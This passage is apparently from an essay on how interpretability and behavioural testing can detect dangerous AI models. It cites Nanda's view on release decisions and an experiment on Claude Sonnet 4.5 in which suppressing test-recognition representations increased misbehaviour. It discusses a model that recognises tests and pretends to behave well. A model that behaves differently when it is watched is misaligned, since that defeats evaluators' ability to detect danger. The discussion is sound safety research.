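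Internal evidence isn't fully independent of behaviour. Researchers usually decide what a feature represents by looking at the texts that activate it and at how the model behaves when they steer with it. If the model has behaved sincerely in all of those cases, they may have no labelled example of its internal activity when it is insincere.

Nanda's position seems the better guide for deciding whether to release a model. A test that halves the chance of missing a danger is worth having, even if it can't prove that the danger is absent, and an internal test may be worth adding simply because it misses different things from behavioural tests. The other side has a good reason to continue its research, because without better ways to read a model's computation, further layers of testing might all fail on a capable model that recognises every test and has no reason to reveal the danger.

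The experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows how far apart these aims still are. Researchers suppressed representations related to testing and saw the model misbehave more, which behavioural tests alone couldn't have shown them. But Anthropic pointed out that this doesn't require strategic deception, because recognising a test might just remind the model of its ethical principles. The result would also fit a model that was pretending to behave well. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to know how the model uses its recognition of a test.
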